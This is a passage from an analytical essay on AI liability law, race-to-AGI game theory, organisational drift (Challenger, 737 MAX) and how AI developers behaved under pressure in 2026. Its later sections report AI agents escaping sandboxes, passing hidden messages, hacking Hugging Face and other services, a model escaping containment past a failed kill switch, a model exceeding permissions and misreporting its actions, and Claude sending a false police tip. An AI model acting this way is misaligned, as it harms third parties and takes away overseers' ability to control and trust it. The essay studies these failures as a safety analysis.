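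The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who also killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that it cut months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o to one week so that it could launch before Google. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Raine had misused the product.

Misaligned agents are more likely to hurt people who never chose to use them, and Congress has begun to consider this problem. In October 2026 the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan published a draft called the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when their agents cause harm. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill by the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable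 for hacking incidents under civil and criminal law. Judging by the law students, criminal liability would influence decision-makers more than civil liability.

Other bills treat AI as an ordinary product. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would let victims, state attorneys general and the federal government sue over defective design or a failure to warn. A later Senate draft would not require plaintiffs to prove that a safer design existed if the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable", according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

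Some proposals would reduce liability. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed to shield developers from lawsuits over mistakes that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make with AI, if the developers published certain documents about their models. The protection would not have covered recklessness.

Congress might also override state law. In June 2026 Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models, though not how people use them. The ban would last three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Technology companies praised the draft and consumer groups objected (Insurance Journal, 2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described Senate negotiations over a bill that would also override state AI laws. In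 exchange, it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block models it judged unsafe.

Such a duty could give courts the kind of national standard that seems to have improved medicine, if victims can sue over a breach. If they can't, only the government could enforce it. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that they are preparing bills on all three subjects for January.

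### Lost benefits, secrecy and delay

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that bills like the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy. Shavell's model supports a version of this worry, because a firm that pays for all the harm its product causes seldom collects all the benefit. Suppose the system in the worked example is worth $8 billion to the world but earns its developer only $5 billion. A careful launch has a total expected cost of $5.6 billion, including care, so the world would gain from it. Under strict liability the developer would bear that whole cost and would not launch. Under negligence a careful developer would expect to pay only $4.6 billion, so the launch would still be profitable.

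This happened in the 1980s, when lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove several American manufacturers out of the market. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured children without proof of fault. Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell and the economist Mitchell Polinsky have estimated that legal and administrative expenses come to about a dollar for every dollar victims receive. Some delay is the purpose of liability for a product that might cause a catastrophe, but most AI products are not that dangerous, and a broad rule would slow them too.

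Liability may also make companies secretive. Lawyers could advise a developer to write down as little as possible about the dangers of its models, because plaintiffs could use those records as evidence, including any frank risk report it published. Staff might also stop using the no-blame reporting schemes on which a good safety culture depends. Weil's proposal might make this worse, since the size of the punitive damages depends on the company's own risk.

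Lawsuits also reveal information. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor who interviewed hospital risk managers, found that some hospitals had learned from malpractice claims about problems they could then correct. The Incidental Economist's *How malpractice suits might be a (small) quality-improvement tool* cautions that claims are a weak and often misleading signal, and that the managers may have overrated them. Lawmakers can also protect particular records. Since 2005, American law has kept certain hospital safety reports out of court while still letting patients sue.

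ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) considers a stronger inducement, immunity from lawsuits for companies that take measures such as outside audits and disclosure. In principle, a company with this immunity can be open about its practices without fear of being sued. But it would also lose its financial reason to spend the $1.6 billion, so the immunity would have to depend on real precautions, and a regulator would have to check them.

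A more serious objection is that courts act after the harm. Liability can prevent harm only if developers expect to be held liable, and people who have been killed cannot sue. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung therefore gave liability a subsidiary role, filling gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability deals directly with the central problem of developers imposing risks on others. It also leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, who usually knows more about the system than a regulator does.

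Weil's reply is weakest for disasters that give no warning. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, he accepts that punitive damages for near misses cannot do much about a risk that is unlikely to produce near misses. A misaligned system that behaved well until it could seize power would be such a risk. Shavell's own list of remedies points towards direct regulation in that case. Regulation can require a precaution before anyone gets hurt and works even on a firm with no assets, but only if the regulator knows what to require.

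Weil also accepts that liability cannot address the effect of one company's launch on its rivals. If a leading laboratory releases a system that harms nobody but makes other laboratories hurry, he thinks it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to hold the first laboratory liable for accidents the others then cause.

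## The objection that competition and organisational drift defeat good intentions

A developer that expected to pay for every accident it caused might still launch a dangerous system if it expected a rival to launch a worse one. Bostrom's note on the race to superintelligence describes this predicament, in which one developer's restraint might only change who causes the disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that fear of a rival gaining a decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners.

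Sociologists who study accidents also object that people who work under pressure for long enough may stop seeing a danger, however sincerely they want to avoid it. If either objection is right, the situation is at fault, and developers with better motives would end up behaving much like the ones they replaced.

### A model of the race

Bostrom's note cites a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and some maximum µ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

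Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. When e is 0, they don't mind who wins, and when e is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is the part of a team's disposition that the model captures. No team in the model is careless, since each knows exactly how much risk it is taking.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. This is easiest to follow when all the capabilities are public. Suppose the leading team is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety s. The runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, and staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. It stays behind as long as

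s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the level of enmity, or complete safety if its lead is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With an enmity of 0.4, the chance is 50 per cent, and with 0.2 it is zero.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has the same enmity. If the two teams differ, then by the same calculation only the runner-up's enmity matters, because the runner-up decides whether to overtake. A leader with no enmity would still have to cut its safety to 0.2 if its rival's enmity were 1. This is a mathematical version of Bostrom's predicament, and it is a strong objection to any plan that reforms only willing developers.

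### How much lower enmity helps

The table gives the probability of disaster when µ is 1. At that value, the most capable team possible, taking every precaution, would only tie with the least capable team taking none.

| Enmity | Two teams, no capabilities known | Two teams, each knows its own | Two teams, all known | Five teams, no capabilities known | Five teams, each knows its own | Five teams, all known |
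|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% | 20% | 58% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% | 0% | 40% | 22% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column where it is not already zero, but modest reductions in enmity often leave the risk very high. With five teams and public capabilities, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk only from 83 to 67 per cent.

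The values in the columns where no team knows any capabilities, even its own, come from balancing a gain against a risk. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also adds a risk of d in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain equals the added risk when s = µ/(en). Safety therefore falls as the number of teams grows, because each team is less likely to be the one whose precautions matter.

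Extra teams usually also raise the risk when capabilities are known. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams skimp on precautions in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

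More surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. The importance of capability (µ) can affect the risk as much as enmity does. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and no information, raising µ from 1 to 4 lowers the risk from 80 to 20 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues think that the technology largely determines µ, so people with identical dispositions could be fairly safe in one race and almost certain to cause a disaster in another.

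Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the result about information by adding luck. In their model, two states compete, and the one that is ahead is more likely, but not certain, to win. Public information is then safer than private information unless small leads usually decide the race, because a state that can see it is far behind may give up. Greater enmity still reduces safety. They also let the states differ in how much they want to avoid a disaster, and found that a careful state takes fewer precautions against a careless rival than against another careful one.

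### When rivals can watch each other

The teams in these models choose a level of safety once, but real developers can watch their rivals and change course. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Hassabis said he thought he would. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

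Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote this exchange and model two firms that advance a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. Stopping ends the danger, and the firms keep the profits from what they have already built. Beyond a certain level of danger, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each can see at once when the other stops, neither goes past that level, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and have no reason to continue. If each finds out only after a long delay, both may race until disaster strikes.

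Stopping a race also depends on trust, because each firm may suspect that the other would never stop. In one illustrative case, a firm takes on average twice as long to notice that its rival has stopped as a race takes to end in disaster. If each firm thinks there is less than about a 9 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Between 9 and 17 per cent, they may stop at once or race forever. At 50 per cent, two firms that are both willing to stop race forever at most about 4 per cent of the time. A less dangerous race takes more trust to stop. If the danger were two-fifths lower, the 9 per cent threshold would rise to 38 per cent.

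*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms care only about profit, yet when the danger is high enough they hold back until safety research catches up. They race when the danger is low, and may do either in between. Restraint is harder to sustain when rivals see a firm's latest capabilities only after a delay, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead. Dispositions matter too, since according to a footnote, restraint would be easier to sustain if firms gave any weight to society's losses.

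Other economists are less hopeful. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe harms every player equally, so it cancels out when each decides whether to wait, and a worse catastrophe deters nobody. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical market size firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Much therefore depends on whether a developer believes its own restraint would lower the risk. If it expects the same disaster anyway, caring more about the disaster gives it no reason to wait.

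*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how little one company can do alone. It models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, figures Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If all three companies accepted the same limit on the share of computing power that goes into research, the race would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4 per cent. If each instead spent a quarter of its computing power on safety without slowing the race, the risk would fall only to 54 per cent. If one company alone adopted the slower pace, its rivals would slow down only part of the way.

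Gan set the strength of competition to make the companies race at the assumed speed, so the model cannot show that real companies are under that much pressure. The model does separate two causes of racing. Averaging two methods of calculation, Gan attributes 65 per cent of the extra risk to the contest for commercial leadership, or 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent. The rest arises because each company ignores the risk it imposes on the others. Companies could remove that second part without any new law, but only if all of them gave full weight to the harm they might do to one another.

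### How careful people come to accept a danger

Competition may force a developer to act against its better judgement, but prolonged pressure can also change that judgement. Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance, expected her study of the *Challenger* disaster to show that NASA managers had broken rules to keep to their schedule. She concluded that they had largely followed the rules.

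Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was never supposed to reach them. From 1981, engineers found that gas sometimes reached the rings and eroded the rubber. They investigated, decided that enough rubber remained, and recorded the erosion as an acceptable risk. When erosion happened again and the shuttle came back safely, this seemed to confirm their analysis.

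On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, advised against launching Challenger the next morning because the cold might stop the O-rings from sealing. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which was incomplete, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The engineers had been made to show that the flight was unsafe, when in principle they had to show that it was safe. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

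The *Challenger* accident happened on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The 24 safe flights before it were weak evidence of safety, because even if the chance of losing a shuttle had been 4 per cent on each flight, there would have been a 38 per cent chance of 24 safe flights in a row. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. NASA lost two shuttles in the programme's 135 flights. The second was *Columbia*, in 2003. The reforms that followed *Challenger* had not prevented the same kind of drift, and managers had come to treat foam striking the shuttle at launch as routine.

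*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, by Emilio Barkett and three co-authors, attributes organisational drift to four mechanisms. Pressure to produce makes safety checks look like obstacles. A run of successes looks like proof of safety. The division of work between departments keeps warnings from reaching people who could act on them, which Vaughan called "structural secrecy". Regulators grow close to the companies they oversee and stop checking them independently.

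Boeing's 737 MAX shows how competition and organisational drift can combine. When Airbus announced a more efficient rival, Boeing decided to fit larger engines to its existing 737, which was faster than designing a new aircraft and spared airlines the cost of simulator training for pilots. The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. MCAS was meant to act only in rare situations, but during development Boeing gave it more power and let it rely on a single sensor. Boeing assessed each change as acceptable.

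The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had left much of the safety analysis to Boeing's own employees. Congressional investigators found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings led MCAS to force two planes into the ground, killing 346 people.

The 737 MAX fits the theory of organisational drift less well than *Challenger* does. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS, so some of the conduct was dishonest. Anyone who blames only the situation would have to explain why those two misled the regulator when others under the same pressure raised concerns.

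### Drift at AI companies

Barkett and colleagues think all four mechanisms are at work in AI development. Companies compete fiercely to be first. They treat good benchmark scores and earlier uneventful launches as evidence that the next model is safe, even though it will be more capable. Safety researchers and product teams work in separate parts of the company, so a worrying test result may never affect the launch decision. The companies also write, apply and enforce their own safety policies, and they have most of the expertise needed to judge those policies.

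Their most troubling claim is that a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift, because the drift happens within the procedures. In the earlier example, the company might have held a review before giving its fifth agent control of its servers. If the reviewers had taken the previous four agents' good behaviour as proof that the fifth was safe, the review would have made the launch look more responsible without making it safer.

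The evidence that AI companies are drifting is thin. Barkett and colleagues chose their cases, which also include Three Mile Island, because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and all three ended in an accident. Such cases can show how drift happens but not how often it leads to failure. If nine in ten organisations under pressure came to tolerate small anomalies and one in a thousand had a disaster, a study of disasters would find tolerated anomalies in about nine in ten cases, even if tolerating them had no effect on the risk.

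Barkett and colleagues accept that the signs of drift they see at AI companies also fit organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. They suggest that companies are probably learning if they revise their safety policies in response to new information about the risks. Drift is more likely if the revisions follow rivals' launches and grow steadily more permissive.

AI developers also know more about this danger than NASA or Boeing did. They employ safety researchers, and some publish warnings about their own products. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness is not enough unless the organisation changes, but concede that this is hard to verify.

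### Are some accidents inevitable?

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, went further in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island. He argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents whatever the attitudes of the people who run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect each other in ways nobody planned or can see at the time, and "tightly coupled", meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open, and contradictory instrument readings led the operators to misunderstand what was happening inside the reactor.

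Perrow thought no style of management could cope with both unexpected interactions and tight coupling, because the first calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise, while the second requires everyone to follow central instructions exactly. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, answered Perrow by studying what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which ran hazardous systems with remarkably few accidents. They found that officers on a carrier give orders in the usual way during routine work, but that authority passes to whoever has the relevant expertise when things get busy. Even a junior sailor who sees something wrong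 on the deck can stop a landing. Perrow had thought this combination of central control and local freedom impossible.

The reply is only partly convincing. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, much as students of disasters choose ones with bad records. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of how the United States had handled its nuclear weapons. He found a long series of close calls, though no accidental nuclear war, and judged Perrow's view more accurate. The US Navy also doesn't lose customers when it delays a landing, so studying its aircraft carriers cannot show whether good habits survive commercial competition.

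Perrow's theory applies fairly well to an AI agent that controls a company's servers, since nobody fully understands the agent's behaviour and it can act faster than anyone can read its logs. The theory applies poorly to the decision to launch the agent, because a company can nearly always wait another week, as NASA could have in 1986. If Perrow is right about such agents, careful developers cannot make them safe by supervising them better, but they can still decline to give them that kind of control.

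### How much choice developers have

Enmity is a fixed input in the race models, but people decide how hostile to be. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Friendlier teams might also agree to take more precautions than each would choose alone. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models races between states, similarly finds that a trailing state that is only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

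Enmity also depends on beliefs, which can be wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that it may be high because rivals hate each other or because losing would be very bad for them. Developers may overestimate how bad losing would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is about states, argues that the expected benefits of racing are smaller than they seem, partly because a rival might steal or sabotage a lead and partly because racing raises the risk that everyone loses control of the technology.

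The atomic bomb project shows how much such beliefs matter. Fear of a German bomb drove it, and Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt about the danger, later said he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would fail. Germany was less committed to the bomb than the Americans supposed. Bostrom cites an account by Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, that Hitler had heard about a possible runaway chain reaction, which may have made him less keen on the weapon. The project also continued after the competition that started it had ended. The Americans tested their bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, when they were still at war with Japan but no longer had a rival bomb to beat.

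Companies in the same circumstances can also behave differently. Tohoku Electric and Tepco had the same regulator and ran nuclear plants on the same coast. In March 2011 the tsunami that wrecked Tepco's Fukushima Daiichi plant also struck Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake but shut down safely. Tohoku Electric had built Onagawa nearly 15 metres above the sea after one of its engineers, Yanosuke Hirai, insisted on more height than his colleagues thought necessary. Tepco had cut the ground at Fukushima down to about 10 metres. In 2008 its own staff calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but its managers put off acting on the result.

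This comparison covers only two plants and is made with hindsight about which company was right. Each company also had a near-monopoly in its own region, so Tohoku Electric, unlike AI developers, did not risk losing customers to Tepco by spending more on safety. Even so, AI companies under similar competitive pressure made widely different promises in the safety frameworks that SaferAI scored, although a promise costs a company much less than a delayed launch.

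## How AI developers have behaved under pressure

Decisions that require a sacrifice test an AI developer's disposition better than promises do. A developer might hold back a model because its leaders care about the harm the model could do, fear a regulator or a scandal, or expect the launch to earn little. Since these motives often favour the same decision, it helps to ask what the company gave up and who inside it could have overruled whom.

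The record is short, and most of it dates from 2026. Nearly all of it concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, which may have more to do with how much they publish than with how they behave. The companies wrote most of the accounts of their own incidents, and much of the rest comes from leaks by worried or former staff. There is also no comparison group, because nobody can rerun the summer of 2026 with a less careful company in OpenAI's place, and companies don't announce the tests they skip.

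### Two promises that gave way

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike went to Anthropic to do similar work.

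Keeping the promise would have meant taking computers away from work that mattered more to OpenAI's leaders. Leike could ask for the computers but couldn't require anyone to provide them, and no law required the company to keep its promise. The public account comes mainly from Leike, but commercial interest is the most likely reason the company didn't keep it.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a bigger promise. It had pledged in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the safety frameworks, not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards for them. Frontier Voices' *Competition*, a web page about rivalry between AI companies, describes this pledge as the core of the policy.

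Anthropic gave several reasons. It was unclear whether its models had crossed some of the policy's danger thresholds, which made it hard to persuade others that the danger was real. American politics had turned against regulation. One company could not implement the policy's strictest safeguards without the rest of the industry. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic promised regular risk reports and a published plan of safety goals instead.

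The race models described earlier predict much the same behaviour from a developer that has a small lead and whose rivals will not wait. But Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast, so the argument also suited its interests, and the decision doesn't show which of the two it acted on. It is clearer that the pledge was weak, because the executives and directors it was meant to restrain could rewrite it, and they did so before it had led to a pause.

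Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned the same month. He gave no specific reason, but in a letter to colleagues quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

Also in February, Anthropic accepted a serious loss for a different principle. It refused to let the American military use Claude without restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Department of War blacklisted the company. Frontier Voices recounts that Altman told OpenAI's staff he shared Anthropic's red lines, and that 70 of them signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". That same week he made a deal with the department on terms the department had refused to offer Anthropic.

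Anthropic's leaders were evidently willing to lose a powerful customer over something they believed in. They also gained admirers, which may have made up for some of the loss. But the dispute was about how a customer would deliberately use the model, and a company can be firm about that and still be careless in checking its own systems.

### What OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face incident

The Hugging Face incident came out of tests in which OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, with fewer safeguards than it applies to its products. OpenAI had no launch date to meet in these tests, and most of the trouble came from a research model that it never planned to release.

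OpenAI meant the AI agents taking the test to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to get online and leave messages for one another. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for answers to the test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that they had also hacked four other services.

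OpenAI had missed earlier signs. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal system. The security team closed the gaps it had found, and the tests resumed. The leaders who dealt with the outage did not know that the agents had been using the system as a message board. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt the message board and were reaching the internet again.

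Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarms went off on 19 July, and it admitted its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot".

This looks like carelessness in the strict sense, since nobody seems to have weighed the danger and accepted it. The people who decided to restart the tests were not the people who had seen the agents misbehaving, which is what Vaughan meant by structural secrecy. They would probably have lost little by waiting another week, because no customer was expecting the results.

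OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest, so many tests ran without it. Proper monitoring would have cost more. When OpenAI extended its monitoring in August, it estimated that this would use about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told Forlini that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring, especially at the frontier". Commercial interest may therefore have contributed indirectly, through a saving that nobody reconsidered as the agents became more capable.

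This account comes mostly from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the events as a failure of communication rather than a decision to take a risk. But the account is unflattering, and METR and the research group Redwood Research published their own investigation of the models' behaviour on the same day.

Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity evaluations and gained unauthorised access. The two companies have different reputations for caution but made much the same mistake, and neither noticed its full extent until something went wrong.

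### The pause in August

Once OpenAI knew, it immediately stopped its models from running in some research projects that could execute code or reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August the company said it was slowing the release of its next model, Astra.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence that the models were aligned. Forlini describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

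Outsiders can't tell how much this cost. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation of the hack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is less than 0.25 per cent of the $6.7 billion that OpenAI reportedly earned in the previous quarter. Any lost time therefore probably mattered more.

OpenAI paused frontier model training for two weeks at an awkward time for its business. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, notes that investors were disappointed by OpenAI's growth. Its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in a quarter, and Anthropic had earned more than $11.5 billion in the same period. A company that cared only about catching up would have had good reason to keep training. But Altman said that new models would still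 arrive soon and that the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

A rule also played a part, since OpenAI's safety framework committed it to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, and the company had decided that Astra might have reached it. But in late July Fortune reported that, according to safety experts, the models behind the Hugging Face attack might already have crossed a line that required a pause. OpenAI itself judges whether a model has crossed the line, so the rule restrains its leaders only when they agree that it applies.

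The main rival explanation for the pause is concern for reputation. It came within a month of OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face and soon after the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, although the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Some of the internet users 刘 quotes suspected the pause was marketing. Others wondered whether companies would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly, since outsiders could not tell the difference.

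The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring system. A company that only wanted good publicity would have had less reason to take on such an expensive system.

What happened at OpenAI resembles what Scholz described in factories, where managers who had neglected a hazard examined it after an accident and then spent money on it. OpenAI's leaders may have had the same values in August as in May, but by August they had more information and the public was watching.

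OpenAI also paused without waiting for its closest rival. On 14 August Anthropic had said that its most capable models did not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip", because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two. OpenAI's two-week pause is a modest counterexample to the claim that nobody can slow down alone, but it is much shorter than the pauses that race models suggest a dangerous technology might need.

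The new safeguards did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment, and OpenAI again paused training of its most powerful models. In August OpenAI had told its teams to stop any suspicious activity they could not explain within 30 minutes. It apparently still had this rule in September and was willing to follow it, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed.

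### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, eight days after the second escape, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) gives the company's explanation in its title. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One tested whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it reported its own actions properly.

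OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public case of a frontier developer giving up a product because of its own alignment tests. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, says people had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it still had plenty to sell. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably delayed one improvement by a month or two.

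The company would have had some commercial reason to make the same decision anyway, since customers do not want an agent that exceeds its permissions and then misdescribes what it did. Tests could reveal this failure, and Carlsmith expects companies to correct such failures for ordinary business reasons. A model that passed every test but that the safety team still distrusted would put much more strain on the company's principles.

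Restraint under public scrutiny is weak evidence of a company's motives or of what it would do in private. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that OpenAI's leaders care about the harm itself or only about embarrassment. Leaders who care would shelve a model with these results nine times in ten. After a summer of bad publicity, leaders who feared only embarrassment might do so six times in ten. Learning that OpenAI shelved the model should then raise the observer's estimate that its leaders care from 50 to 60 per cent. If nobody had been paying attention and the second kind of leader would have shelved it only one time in ten, the estimate would rise to 90 per cent.

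Jain's team got the result it presumably wanted, and no public account suggests that the executives disagreed. OpenAI's leaders had kept the power to decide without the company's safety committee, according to the SaferAI assessment discussed earlier. It is still unknown whether they would use that power against a popular launch.

### Anthropic's tests on the live internet

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

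In one incident counted as "minimal", a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, so it seems to have misled nobody. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The suspension probably made some tests less realistic, because an agent that can't reach the internet can't show what it would do there. Anthropic could still sell Claude and train its successor, so the suspension was a smaller sacrifice than OpenAI's pause, although it applied to every internal evaluation. It also came late, since Anthropic had disclosed three cases of unauthorised access during tests in July, and some of its evaluations were still using the live internet in October.

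Anthropic made the decision itself, and no regulator is known to have demanded it. Reputation is one likely motive, because real organisations had been affected and at least one was angry. Legal risk may be another, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and American companies can be sued for hiding serious problems from investors. Care for outsiders may have mattered too, but the decision can be explained without it.

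### Staff who resigned and staff whom OpenAI dismissed

Employees see decisions that AI companies never announce, and by autumn 2026 many employees were unhappy. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers at frontier companies as leading a revolt.

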